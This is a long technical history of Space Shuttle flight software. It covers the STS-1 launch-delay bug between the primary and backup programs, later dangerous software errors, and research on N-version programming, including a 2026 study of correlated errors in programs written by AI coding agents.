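When *Columbia* lifted off, the engineers still could not explain why the start time had been in the past. The calculation was too quick for the chosen time to pass before it finished. An IBM analyst then realised that the calculation might have finished in time and that the computer might have had the wrong current time. A laboratory simulation confirmed that the timer queue had not been empty. Garman dates this discovery to Sunday afternoon, about eight hours after launch, while Spotz remembers it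 as Sunday morning, with *Columbia* already in orbit.

### Why testing missed it

A test could reveal the fault only if it met three uncommon conditions. It had to start the computers from scratch, but most simulations began from a saved point to save time and money. It had to use real telemetry equipment, because simulated equipment did not reproduce the timing accurately enough. It also had to include the backup, or someone had to be checking PASS against telemetry. Macina thought the Shuttle Avionics Integration Laboratory in Houston, which had the real equipment, was the most likely place to catch the error, but tests there usually began from saved points too.

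Computer time was also scarce. Engineers tested PASS and the backup in other facilities before passing them to the Houston laboratory. Orr (2015) recalls in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* that, before the first flight, these facilities could run either three tests with one computer each or one test with three computers. A test of the backup following PASS therefore used all of this capacity and included only two primary computers.

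Reading the code was no more likely to expose the fault. Nobody had reason to connect a delay in a routine that set up data buses with the alignment of telemetry, and Garman believed no analysis tool of the time could have found the link.

Even a test that could trigger the error would usually have passed. After the flight, the Houston laboratory spent eight hours switching computers off and on to reproduce the error, and it appeared on the 75th attempt. If each restart has a 1 in 67 chance of triggering the error, there is about one chance in three that 75 restarts in a row will all succeed. Testers would need about 200 restarts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the error once, which would take more than 20 hours at the laboratory's pace. They would also need to suspect the start-up sequence before spending that time on it.

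The error apparently occurred in a laboratory about four months before the flight. Garman describes how easy it was to dismiss such an event. The testers would try again, fail to repeat it, and wonder whether the laboratory equipment had caused it or another software change had already fixed it. Spotz, by contrast, said IBM had never seen the inconsistency in tens of thousands of hours of testing. Both accounts could be true if the people who saw the error did not recognise it as a fault in PASS.

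### Two ways of sharing a computer's time

PASS scheduled tasks by priority, while the backup ran them in fixed time slots. Garman called this mismatch one of the root causes of the delay. Carlow explains that most earlier flight programs were small and used fixed slots. Such a program is easier to test because it behaves the same way every time, but programmers must make sure that every task fits its slot, and the program is awkward to change later. IBM chose priority scheduling because it expected PASS to have many more functions and to change often.

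Macina described a simulation of a landing test in which engineers took away processing time until the demand on the computer reached an effective 120 percent. Only flight control kept running and the displays went dead, but the pilot still landed from 20,000 feet with a little difficulty. By contrast, Tomayko notes that in a program with fixed time slots, tasks that get bogged down tend to delay the whole cycle.

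The same flexibility was a problem for the backup, which needed PASS to request data at predictable times. Garman warned that PASS could return to irregular timing under enough stress. This was proper behaviour for PASS and usually successful, but it could leave the backup unable to follow. The crew would then have to choose between a primary system under stress and a backup that was no longer following it. Garman writes that the normal choice was to stay with PASS. The backup was therefore most likely to stop following PASS in some of the conditions in which the crew might want to use it.

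The different scheduling methods were also a main reason for having the backup. Mangieri, Garman and Vice (2012) recall in *Spacecraft Avionics Software development then and now* that almost all the errors still turning up in PASS involved unpredictable timing and the order in which processes ran. A timing coincidence that caused an error in one operating system was very unlikely to occur in the other. Making the two systems more alike would have helped the backup follow PASS but weakened this protection.

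Mangieri and colleagues call the work of making the backup follow PASS the root of the bug, which is a stronger claim than Garman made in 1981. The sequence of events supports Garman's more limited claim. The two changes that caused the late start had nothing to do with the backup, and PASS could have made the same error without one. The backup made an otherwise harmless shift in timing a reason not to launch. IBM had tied most tasks to the cycle counter for the backup's benefit. Uplink polling was one of the few exceptions, and its separate schedule would have been harmless if the count had started on time.

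### Did the backup do its job?

Chevers, who worked on the backup, interprets the event favourably, saying that the backup detected a timing error in the primary system and alerted the launch team. PASS did contain a real error, which all four primary computers shared, and only the backup revealed it. To that extent, the backup did what NASA had added it to do.

But the backup used PASS's cycle count to measure time, so it was late too, and it rejected the polls that were on time. It could detect that two parts of PASS disagreed but could not identify which part was wrong. If IBM had tied uplink polling to the same counter, every request would have been late by the same amount. The backup would have joined the primary computers normally, and the error would probably have gone unnoticed unless someone had compared PASS with the telemetry. The discovery therefore depended on an inconsistency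 inside PASS as well as on the separate backup.

Chevers also writes that later analysis showed the mission could have flown successfully with the error. The backup would have bypassed the mistimed data, and would have corrected itself if the crew had engaged it. Garman agrees that the bug was not critical to the flight, and calls it "otherwise benign" in a later account, *STS-1 Failure to Sync* (2006). The case that the mission could have succeeded is strongest for a flight in which PASS kept working, since the four primary computers were in step and nothing essential depended on their alignment with telemetry.

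It is less certain that the backup could have taken over safely. Once engaged, it would have made its own data requests, so the timing of PASS's polls would no longer have mattered. But until then, it would have had to track the Shuttle's position using whatever data it was still accepting. It had all the important sensor readings if Spotz was right, but if Garman was right, it was ignoring two of the four strings, and a failure on either of the others could have left it with very little data.

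The controllers had none of this analysis on the morning of 10 April. Chevers notes that it was not finished until several days after the launch. They knew that the backup was not following the primary system but not why, and they would lose only time by delaying on the ground.

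## Would the backup have saved the crew from the errors that were found?

No crew ever engaged the backup in flight. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) noted this from the flight log 15 years into the programme, and it was still true when the Shuttle retired in 2011. The best evidence is therefore the errors that engineers found in PASS on the ground. Orr, who tested PASS before the first flight, reviewed the errors that could have destroyed the vehicle and recorded whether engaging the backup would have worked in each case.

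### Fifteen dangerous errors

Orr describes 15 errors individually, all discovered between September 1981 and April 1988. In the table below, "flown" means that at least one crew flew with the error in a form that could have caused harm.

| Found | What PASS would have done wrong | Flown? | Would the backup have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 1981 | Stopped in all four computers after two engine failures about a second apart | Yes | Yes |
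| April 1986 | Overwritten operating system data after the crew typed an invalid number | Yes | Yes |
| Oct 1986 | Stopped healthy computers while reassigning data buses after a hardware fault | Yes | Yes |
| March 1987 | Lost guidance during a transatlantic abort | No | Yes |
| Aug 1987 | Failed to share news of a satellite-navigation fault among the computers | No | Yes |
| April 1988 | Misread the status of a propellant valve, so that the computers could disagree | No | Yes |
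| July 1984 | Mistimed the commands to separate the boosters | On the pad only | Only within four seconds |
| July 1986 | Mixed ascent and entry control routines after early engine failures | Yes | If the vehicle was still in a recoverable state |
| April 1988 | Failed to raise engine power after an engine failure at lift-off | Yes | If the crew noticed in time |
| April 1985 | Failed to switch a steering filter while the boosters were burning | No | If the crew noticed |
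| Dec 1985 | Failed to warn of an engine failure during a propellant dump | No | If the crew noticed |
| March 1986 | Fired steering jets that had no propellant | Yes | No |
| Oct 1982 | Failed to shut off 20 jets and their propellant link | No | No |
| Sept 1987 | Opened a propellant link when the main engines shut down | No | No |
| March 1983 | Sent guidance data to the backup in the wrong order | No | No, although PASS itself would have worked |

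The backup would have worked in six of the 15 cases. In another five, it would have worked only if the crew engaged it in time or the vehicle was still in a recoverable state. It could not have helped in three cases because the propellant system or other hardware was already in a bad state. In the remaining case, PASS would have flown correctly, but the backup would have steered wrongly after engagement. Of the six errors in software that flew, the backup would have worked for three, might have worked for two, and could not have helped with one.

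Most of these outcomes are Orr's engineering judgements, although the backup took over successfully in the simulator for at least two of the errors. The tally also isn't a success rate, because some errors were far more likely than others. Orr puts the chance of the booster-separation error at 1 in 6 and the lift-off error at roughly 1 in 100,000. Some of Orr's other figures assume a rare emergency has already begun, so the figures cannot be added together.

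Five of the six errors that the backup could handle would have disrupted PASS's operating system or the agreement between its computers. The backup was most separate from PASS in these two areas.

Orr also gives a total of 17 errors, taken from a list of errors in released code that the project kept while the Shuttle was in service. Six flew in a form that could have caused harm, and one was aboard for a launch attempt that never left the ground. Both counts match the individual descriptions. No crew was exposed to the other ten, because seven never flew and three flew only in dormant code, which the computers could not run on those missions. The individual descriptions include only eight errors of this kind, which explains why the two totals differ by two.

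The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) gives a slightly different count of 16 released errors, eight in flown code. Like Orr, it reports that none of them occurred in flight. Twelve less serious PASS errors did occur in flight, and three of those threatened the mission but not the crew.

### The simulator lock-up of 1981

The crew of the second Shuttle flight returned to Houston for more training when their launch was delayed. On 30 September 1981, they practised an emergency landing at Rota, in Spain, with all three main engines failed. As PASS changed to its program for abort entry, all four computers stopped and a large X appeared on each display they controlled. The crew engaged the backup after ten seconds, and it took over successfully.

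The fault was in a routine that linked two propellant systems. The orbiter had large engines for manoeuvring in orbit and small jets for steering, with separate tanks. In some emergencies PASS opened valves between the systems so that the jets could burn the large engines' propellant. Orr explains the failure as follows:

1. The routine needed several passes to finish its work, and it used a stored number to keep track of the next step.
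2. The third main engine failed between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second. This restarted the routine before it had finished, without resetting the number.
3. The number now pointed to a step that did not exist. The routine had no check for this, so the computer jumped into unrelated code.
4. That code corrupted the processor's status record, which holds the address of the next instruction and the settings for interrupts. The change switched on an overflow alarm that PASS normally left off.
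5. The operating system logged the alarm, restored the same corrupted record and immediately met the alarm again. It repeated this every 345 microseconds and ran nothing else.

The four computers had identical software and data, so they all made the same jump. Jack Clemons of IBM gave Spector and Gifford a slightly different account, in which the crew had stopped an earlier run of the routine. In both accounts, the cause was the number that PASS failed to reset.

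NASA had added the backup for this kind of failure, and the dead displays made the failure obvious. Even so, the crew took ten seconds to engage the backup. Later flight rules set ten seconds as the limit for powered ascent but allowed longer in gliding flight, which is closer to this case. The backup also could not restore the failed engines, and Clemons thought a real Shuttle would probably have had difficulty landing. Only the first flight had the error, and its two astronauts had ejection seats.

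IBM had seen milder errors of this kind in other routines that needed several passes. It asked three recent recruits to devise a systematic way to look for them, and they wrote seven questions to ask about each routine. In a trial on a handful of routines, analysts using the questions found every known error and raised a few false alarms. A search of the whole program then produced about 35 suspected errors, of which 17 were real (not the 17 on Orr's list). The only serious one could have caused PASS to lose its safety checks on the solid rocket boosters during ascent if there had been a hold in the countdown, and IBM corrected it before the second flight.

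### Four seconds to separate the boosters

On 26 June 1984, the launch of mission STS-41D stopped six seconds before lift-off. While the crew waited for another attempt, engineers found a timing problem in the commands that would have separated the solid rocket boosters.

PASS fired the separation charges by sending an "arm" command and then a "fire" command to a device called the Master Events Controller. Software changes since the first flight had allowed two modules to run in the same 40-millisecond cycle, which upset the interval between the commands. Orr puts the chance of this at 1 in 6. Engineers first believed that the controller would work anyway, but asked for a test of the actual hardware. In late August, with the launch hours away, the test showed that the controller would not work.

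The backup could have repeated the separation commands, but only until PASS disconnected the boosters' 28-volt power, which it did after attempting separation, as its requirements specified. The crew would therefore have had only four seconds to notice that the boosters were still attached, decide that PASS was at fault and engage the backup. The crew in the 1981 simulation had taken ten seconds to respond to a much more obvious failure.

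NASA delayed the launch by two days, corrected the software and changed the requirement that had created the four-second limit. The mission flew on 30 August. If the June launch had gone ahead, the crew would have flown with the error.

After an unsuccessful separation, PASS would have cut the power as designed, so this was not a programming error, but the cut-off would have removed the backup's means of recovery. Anyone checking the two programs separately could easily have missed this, because the danger depended on what PASS did to the hardware before the backup took control.

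### Jets without propellant

In March 1986, while reviewing code for the Shuttle's new computers, IBM found another error in the routine that linked the propellant systems. Orr lists 24 missions that flew with the error, beginning with the first.

The error could occur only if two engines failed. After the first failure, the crew would choose an abort meant to bring the orbiter back to a runway, and PASS would begin rearranging the propellant valves to burn off propellant through the rear jets. If a second engine failed within the next 1.5 seconds, the Shuttle would need those jets to control its roll. PASS was then supposed to switch the valves in a different order that kept propellant flowing to the jets throughout. Because of the error, an important value changed partway through the sequence, and PASS could fire the jets while they had no propellant.

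Firing the jets in this state would disable them. PASS would also stop using them, and the crew would lose roll control with one engine still running. Engaging the backup would replace the faulty software, but the jets would still have no working propellant path.

IBM's search after the simulator lock-up should have found this error, because it was in the same kind of code. Orr believes that an analyst examined the value concerned but wrongly dismissed the problem because the requirements for changing from one type of abort to the other were confusing. Testing also missed the error, because simulator crews rarely practised such aborts and it could occur only during a single 1.5-second window in each ascent.

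The other two errors that the backup could not have handled also involved the link between the propellant systems. One came from a mistake in units. PASS was supposed to end a propellant dump when the orbiter's acceleration passed 0.05 g, which is about 1.61 feet per second squared. Someone supplied 1.61 without converting it to g, and PASS treated it as 1.61 g. IBM had released the change after inspecting the code but without testing it. A crew found the error in the simulator in October 1982, before it could fly.

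### What the crew had to notice

The crew had to recognise a PASS failure before they could engage the backup, and Garman writes that astronauts trained to make that decision quickly. Of the 17 errors on the project's list, 15 could cause harm only during ascent, when the crew had the least time to decide.

A complete stop was easy to recognise, but several of the errors would have left PASS running normally in most respects. If an engine failed within 40 milliseconds of booster ignition, PASS would not detect the loss, because a variable that recorded how many engines had been working started at zero instead of three. It would therefore not order the remaining engines to compensate. The displays would have stayed on while the Shuttle followed a path that could eventually overstress or overheat it. Orr thinks the backup could have recovered only if the crew had identified the problem before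 the situation became critical.

The error found in December 1985 would have been even harder to notice. PASS would not have warned the crew if a manoeuvring engine failed during a propellant dump, so they would have had to realise that a warning was missing. The procedures called for the crew to engage the backup when they lost control of the vehicle, but by then it might have been too late to recover it. In cases like these, the backup's calculations were useful only if they helped the crew see that something was wrong.

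A crew that switched to the backup too readily could have endangered a flight that PASS was controlling correctly. In March 1983, staff preparing the training simulator for the eighth flight found that PASS was sending the backup four guidance values in the wrong order. These values adjusted the ascent path for launch-day winds. PASS would have flown correctly, but if the crew had engaged the backup during ascent, its guidance would not have worked properly. The 1993 National Research Council assessment states that the Shuttle flew with this error. Orr states that it never did, and his account is more convincing because he gives the date and circumstances of the discovery.

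### How likely was a fatal software error?

NASA estimated the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew from each known cause. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used what NASA had learned in 30 years of flights to calculate what the risk had been at different times, including on the first flight. Orr reports these results:

| | First flight, 1981 | STS-133, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of vehicle and crew from any cause | 1 in 12 | 1 in 90 |
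| Loss from a flight software error during ascent | 1 in 600 | 1 in 4,400 |
| Rank of software among the causes | 7th | 6th |

Software made up about 2 percent of the total risk in both years. It rose in rank even though its risk fell about sevenfold, because other risks fell too.

The two software figures measure slightly different things. The figure for the first flight is the chance that a software error would cause a catastrophe and the ejection seats would then fail to save the crew. The chance of a software catastrophe was therefore higher than 1 in 600. If the seats had worked half the time, for example, it would have been 1 in 300. Later crews had no ejection seats, so the software must have improved by more than the table suggests. Both figures leave out errors during entry.

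Orr does not say whether the estimates allow for the crew's use of the backup. They therefore cannot show how much safety it added.

NASA added software to the Shuttle's risk assessment late. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, lists the hazards generally assessed as equipment failures, leaks, external hazards, structural failures and human errors. Orr writes that his analysis contributed to NASA's decision to include PASS. The 2009 assessment put the risk from debris and small meteoroids in orbit at 1 in 277, about 16 times the later estimate for ascent software.

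### Was NASA right to keep the backup?

Humphrey and Price explain that NASA kept the backup after the test flights because errors were still turning up in PASS and many more changes were coming. Orr's later review supports that reasoning, since 11 of the 15 errors entered PASS, or became able to cause harm, through changes made after the first flight.

More than 300 old errors were still in PASS when NASA lost the orbiter *Challenger* and its crew in January 1986, in an accident that software did not cause. NASA and its contractors searched the software again before flights resumed in September 1988 and found five of the six dangerous errors that had flown. If NASA had removed the backup after the fourth flight, crews would have flown 21 more missions with at least one of these errors and no second program. The backup could have dealt with two of the five, and possibly two more.

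The case for keeping the backup later weakened. Orr records no dangerous errors discovered in flown software after flights resumed in 1988. Some may have remained, but the same search methods had by then found several that had been present since 1981.

Orr's list covers errors in PASS, including one in the data it sent to the backup, but not errors in the backup's own code. The National Research Council committee that examined the Shuttle's software in 1992 found weaknesses in how NASA checked the two programs together. The independent checking contractor had written four reports of life-threatening problems between the two programs. One problem could have shut down all the main engines. The other three could have led to the loss of the orbiter and crew if the crew had needed the backup during an ascent abort. Orr does not credit this contractor with finding any of the 15 errors, so these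 four appear to be additional.

The committee called the approach to checking the connection inadequate. Each developer inspected its own software and relied on written descriptions of the other program. Many groups then tested the combined system, but the committee could not find any coordinated analysis of PASS and the backup as one system. In later notes to its interim report, it clarified that it had not reviewed the connection's specification. It was concerned that the programmers had made mistakes in implementing the specification and that their testing had missed some of them.

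The committee also found that the developers gave little attention in their inspections to unusual conditions, such as hardware failures and crew mistakes. This was a particular weakness for a backup, because the crew would need it only when something had already gone wrong. The committee cites a study by Herbert Hecht for NASA, which found that rare conditions were the leading cause of the software problems discovered late in testing. Hecht estimated that handling rare conditions better at earlier stages could have avoided more than half of all the failures in the sample.

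In one respect, PASS received a more thorough check than the backup. After a problem with arithmetic precision, the independent contractor found more than 3,400 places in PASS where the code mixed numbers of different precision. The contractor lacked the time and resources to repeat the analysis on the backup. However, Rockwell's coding rules for the backup already required programmers to justify such mixing in writing if it could lose precision, while IBM's inspection process for PASS did not prohibit the practice.

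Intermetrics, the independent contractor, checked both PASS and the backup. It had also supplied their shared compiler and written part of the backup for the first orbital flights. It therefore knew both programs well, but any blind spot it had could affect the checking of both. NASA planned to end this independent checking in October 1992, partly to save $3.2 million a year. The National Research Council committee opposed the plan and concluded that the software process was not adequate without independent checking.

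These findings bear on Garman's doubt that the backup made the whole system more reliable. Suppose that, without a backup, PASS errors would destroy one Shuttle in every 4,400 flights. If the backup succeeded in six cases out of 15, it would prevent one loss in every 11,000 flights. If it also succeeded in all five of the uncertain cases, it would prevent one loss in every 6,000 flights. The backup would improve safety overall only if it prevented more losses than it caused through faults in the connection, added complexity and crews engaging it unnecessarily.

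This calculation gives only a sense of scale, because it treats all 15 errors as equally likely. But it shows that a backup against a rare failure can do more harm than good even if it very rarely causes trouble. The four reports on the connection make this risk a practical concern, although the committee did not estimate how likely any of those problems was.

Garman also mentioned that the backup may have served as a crutch while PASS matured. If the backup made PASS's developers less careful, it may have increased the number of errors it was there to catch. Orr's record cannot show whether this happened, because every version of PASS that flew had the backup beside it.

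## Do separately written programs fail separately?

The Shuttle had only one pair of separately written flight programs, so its record cannot show how often such programs fail together. Researchers have studied this by having many people write the same program independently, running all the versions on the same inputs, and counting *coincident failures*, where two or more versions fail on the same input. In these experiments, versions failed together much more often than they would by chance. Running several versions still reduced failures, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently.

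### The promise of N-version programming

In *N-version programming*, several teams independently write a program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter selects the majority answer. The other versions can outvote a mistake that only one team made, whereas identical copies would all contain it. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis developed the idea in the 1970s.

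Advocates of multi-version programming assumed that the versions would fail independently, like computers that break down at random, so that two would very rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). The paper reports that some people argued each version would need less testing because voting among the versions would make up for its faults, and that someone suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

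But hardware wears out at random, whereas chance affects software failure through which inputs arrive, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*. Each version fails on a fixed set of inputs, and two versions fail together on any input in both sets. Separate teams can produce different sets, but these may still overlap more than they would by chance.

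### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson had students write 27 versions of a program from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program was for an imaginary anti-missile system. It had to check radar echoes against 15 conditions and combine the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. One condition was whether a set of echoes would fit inside a circle of a given radius.

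The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other, and they sent questions by email. If a question revealed a flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. Knight and Leveson had taken the specification from an earlier experiment and rewritten it to remove the ambiguities found there. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each got a different set, so that a shared set would not remove the same faults from all of them.

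The researchers then ran each program on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared the program's 241 output values with those of a trusted reference program, which had already run several million test cases. They counted any difference or crash as a failure.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the other 21 each succeeded on more than 99 percent of the inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together:

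| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Even programs that fail independently would sometimes fail on the same input. To estimate how often, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate the chance that none would fail on an input and the chance that exactly one would. Subtracting both from 1 gives *P*, the chance that two or more would fail. Over *n* inputs, the expected number of coincident failures is *nP*. They did not print this number, but their formula and listed failure rates give about 127, a tenth of what they observed.

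To check whether luck could explain the difference, they calculated how many standard deviations the observed count, *K*, was above the expected one:

*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*)) = 100.51

A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

The common faults appeared in programs from both universities, so the students' shared surroundings were not the main cause. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed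 every time the second did.

Programs could also fail together without containing the same mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to their causes and found apparently different errors that showed up on the same inputs. Some special cases were hard to handle in several parts of the program. A reviewer who looked only for identical mistakes would therefore miss some of these joint failures.

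Majority voting still reduced failures roughly 17-fold. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average group of three failed on about 40. Given the programs' individual failure rates, the average group would have failed on only about one input in a million if the failures had been independent.

### The critics and the reply

Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

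The critics mainly complained that the students had used a casual process, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed Avižienis's published description of the method. Their programs had also failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) with published failure rates. The critics had used students too. In their latest experiment they paid the students and had them work in pairs during the summer, but Knight and Leveson could not see why this would make them less likely to make the same mistakes as each other. One of Knight and Leveson's participants had more than ten years of professional experience, and his program failed on some of the same inputs as one by a student with no professional experience.

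Joseph considered 200 tests far too few for safety-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed, but explained that these tests only decided which programs entered the experiment, and that the students had already tested their own work. They also cited a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. This is plausible because testers may overlook the same unusual cases that programmers do.

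The critics also said the problem was too small to allow much variety. Its specification was six pages long, while the specification for the critics' latest experiment, an aircraft control program, was 64 pages long. Knight and Leveson replied that their specification was short because it let the programmers choose their methods. The longer specification prescribed many of the calculations, which made the programs more alike. Both programs were small by industrial standards.

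Joseph also objected to the definition of failure, because if most versions fail but give different wrong answers, no wrong answer wins the vote. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it produces no answer when someone needs one. Their reply is convincing for an aircraft in flight, which must keep steering, but weaker for a machine that can stop safely whenever its computers disagree.

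Finally, the critics said that their own results were different, since only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 removed before acceptance in their aircraft experiment. But Knight and Leveson pointed out that this counted similar faults, not coincident failures, and that nobody had published a test of independence for those programs. A NASA-led team that included Kelly had meanwhile run an experiment with 20 programs from four universities, and it also rejected independence.

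Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, agrees more with the critics about the size of the effect. In a later flight control experiment with tighter procedures and much more testing, 11 of 12 versions had no known faults at the end, so known faults could not make two versions fail together. Bishop also argues that the anti-missile program may have been close to a worst case because of an effect called *error masking*.

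Suppose an output should be "true" when any one of several conditions is true. A program that wrongly calculates one condition as true will give a wrong output only when all the others are false, because any other true condition masks the mistake. A second program that makes an unrelated mistake of this kind in another condition can fail only on the same inputs. If the correct output is false for only one input in 50, the two programs will fail together 50 times as often as independent programs with the same failure rates. The anti-missile program contained many conditions of this kind, and Bishop estimates that masking could make coincident failures ten or even a hundred times as frequent.

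This affects how far the tenfold excess applies to other programs, but not the finding that the versions were dependent. NASA's programs had little room for masking and still failed together. Accounts differ on how much voting helped them. Bishop reports that a group of three failed a quarter as often as a single version, while the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply imply that it failed about a thirtieth as often.

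In another respect, Knight and Leveson's experiment may have been too favourable to separately written programs, because they had cleaned up the specification. Bishop found that specifications were the main source of common faults in most early experiments. In a German study of reactor shutdown software, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found in total, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Programmers had found most of their own mistakes, while ambiguities and omissions in the specification remained. The Shuttle's two programs had largely the same functional requirements, so they were also open to this kind of shared fault.

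### The 2026 repetition with AI programmers

Programming teams are expensive, but AI coding agents can produce many versions cheaply. These agents are language models with tools to write, run and correct programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with five agent systems, which ran 23 models between them. The systems were Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Each model attempted the original specification in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 entry tests.

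On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, but the other 21 did not fail independently. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. This excess was smaller than in 1986 but still too large to attribute to chance (*z* = 29.20).

Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake in two conditions that depend on the smallest circle containing three points. Many of the programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13, so a faulty program would report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 8. The published counts imply that 18 programs, several in each language, all failed on the same 419 inputs.

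Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. This is convincing for two other conditions, where the wording allowed two ways of measuring an angle, and the two gave different answers in borderline cases. But whether three points fit inside a circle has only one right answer, so the circle mistake looks more like the human errors of 1986, in which several programmers took the same wrong shortcut.

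Changing the language or the agent made only a small difference to whether programs failed together. The table covers pairs in which both programs failed at least once. (The same-language figures follow by subtraction from the published totals.)

| Pair of programs | Pairs | Failed on exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same language | 64 | 40 (63%) |
| Different languages | 146 | 81 (55%) |
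| Same agent system | 52 | 34 (65%) |
| Different agent systems | 158 | 87 (55%) |

Ron and colleagues did not separate the effect of the model from that of the agent system. Each system except OpenCode ran models from a single developer, so changing the system usually meant changing the model family too. None of the 11 Codex programs that entered the experiment failed. The choice of system therefore seems to have had more effect on whether a program failed than on which inputs it failed on. Each model wrote only one program per language, so another run could give different counts. Developers have also released newer models since then.

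Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the individual failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. Voting could not correct the circle mistake in any group with at least two of the 18 programs that shared it, because the faulty programs formed a majority on all 419 inputs.

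### Why independent work produces dependent failures

A year before the 1986 experiment appeared, Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle than others.

Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for one specification. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the fraction of these programs that would fail on it. Eckhardt and Lee called this the intensity of coincident errors, and later authors usually call it the *difficulty* of the input. The chance that two programs fail together then follows in four steps:

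1. Choose two programs at random, without letting the choice of one affect the other, and choose one input *x* for both.
2. Each program fails on that input with probability *θ*(*x*), so both fail with probability *θ*(*x*)².
3. Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of *θ*², written E[*θ*²].
4. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

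The result is:

P(both fail) = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

The first term is the estimate for independent failures, because E[*θ*] is the average program's failure rate. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. On average, programs chosen this way therefore fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

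Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that don't influence each other but are tossed under the same conditions. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall. If their results were independent, both would land tails on 0.25 of the throws, but they actually do so on 0.26, the average of 0.4² and 0.6².

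The effect can be much larger in software, where most inputs are easy and a few are hard. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a hard input with probability 0.1 and never fails on the others. Each version's average failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so assuming independence would put the probability that both fail at 0.001², or one in a million. But both versions fail on a hard input with probability 0.1², so the actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is 100 times that estimate.

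| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs if independent | Failures per million inputs with 1% hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two versions, system fails only if both fail | 1 | 100 |
| Three versions, majority vote | about 3 | 280 |

In this example, a second version that can take over would still prevent nine out of ten failures. Someone who multiplied the two failure rates would wrongly expect it to prevent 999 out of 1,000.

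Adding versions can reduce failures far less than independence would predict, and on some inputs it makes the vote worse. Eckhardt and Lee worked through an invented but plausible spread of input difficulty in which a single version fails on about two inputs in 10,000. Using five versions reduced failures about 100-fold, while the formula that assumes independent failures predicted a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. Reaching a failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, instead of the five needed under independence. If more than half of all possible versions fail on an input, adding versions makes a correct vote on it less likely. For example, if 60 percent of versions fail on an input, a single version is wrong 60 percent of the time, but a majority vote among three is wrong 65 percent of the time.

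These results are averages over many possible programs, so the formula can't give a figure for a particular pair such as PASS and the BFS. Any one pair can do better or worse than the average, and may have no failing inputs in common. But for flight software, the hard inputs are likely to include rare combinations, such as a second engine failing moments after the first, and a crew is most likely to need the backup in those situations.

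### Making the second program different

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both programs come from the same imaginary collection, so the same inputs are difficult for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that must use different methods. An input that is difficult for one method might be easy for the other. With a separate difficulty function for each method, the formula becomes:

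P(both fail) = E[*θ*<sub>A</sub>] × E[*θ*<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(*θ*<sub>A</sub>, *θ*<sub>B</sub>)

The last term is the *covariance*, which, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is positive if programs written with the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. If it is negative, two programs can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent.

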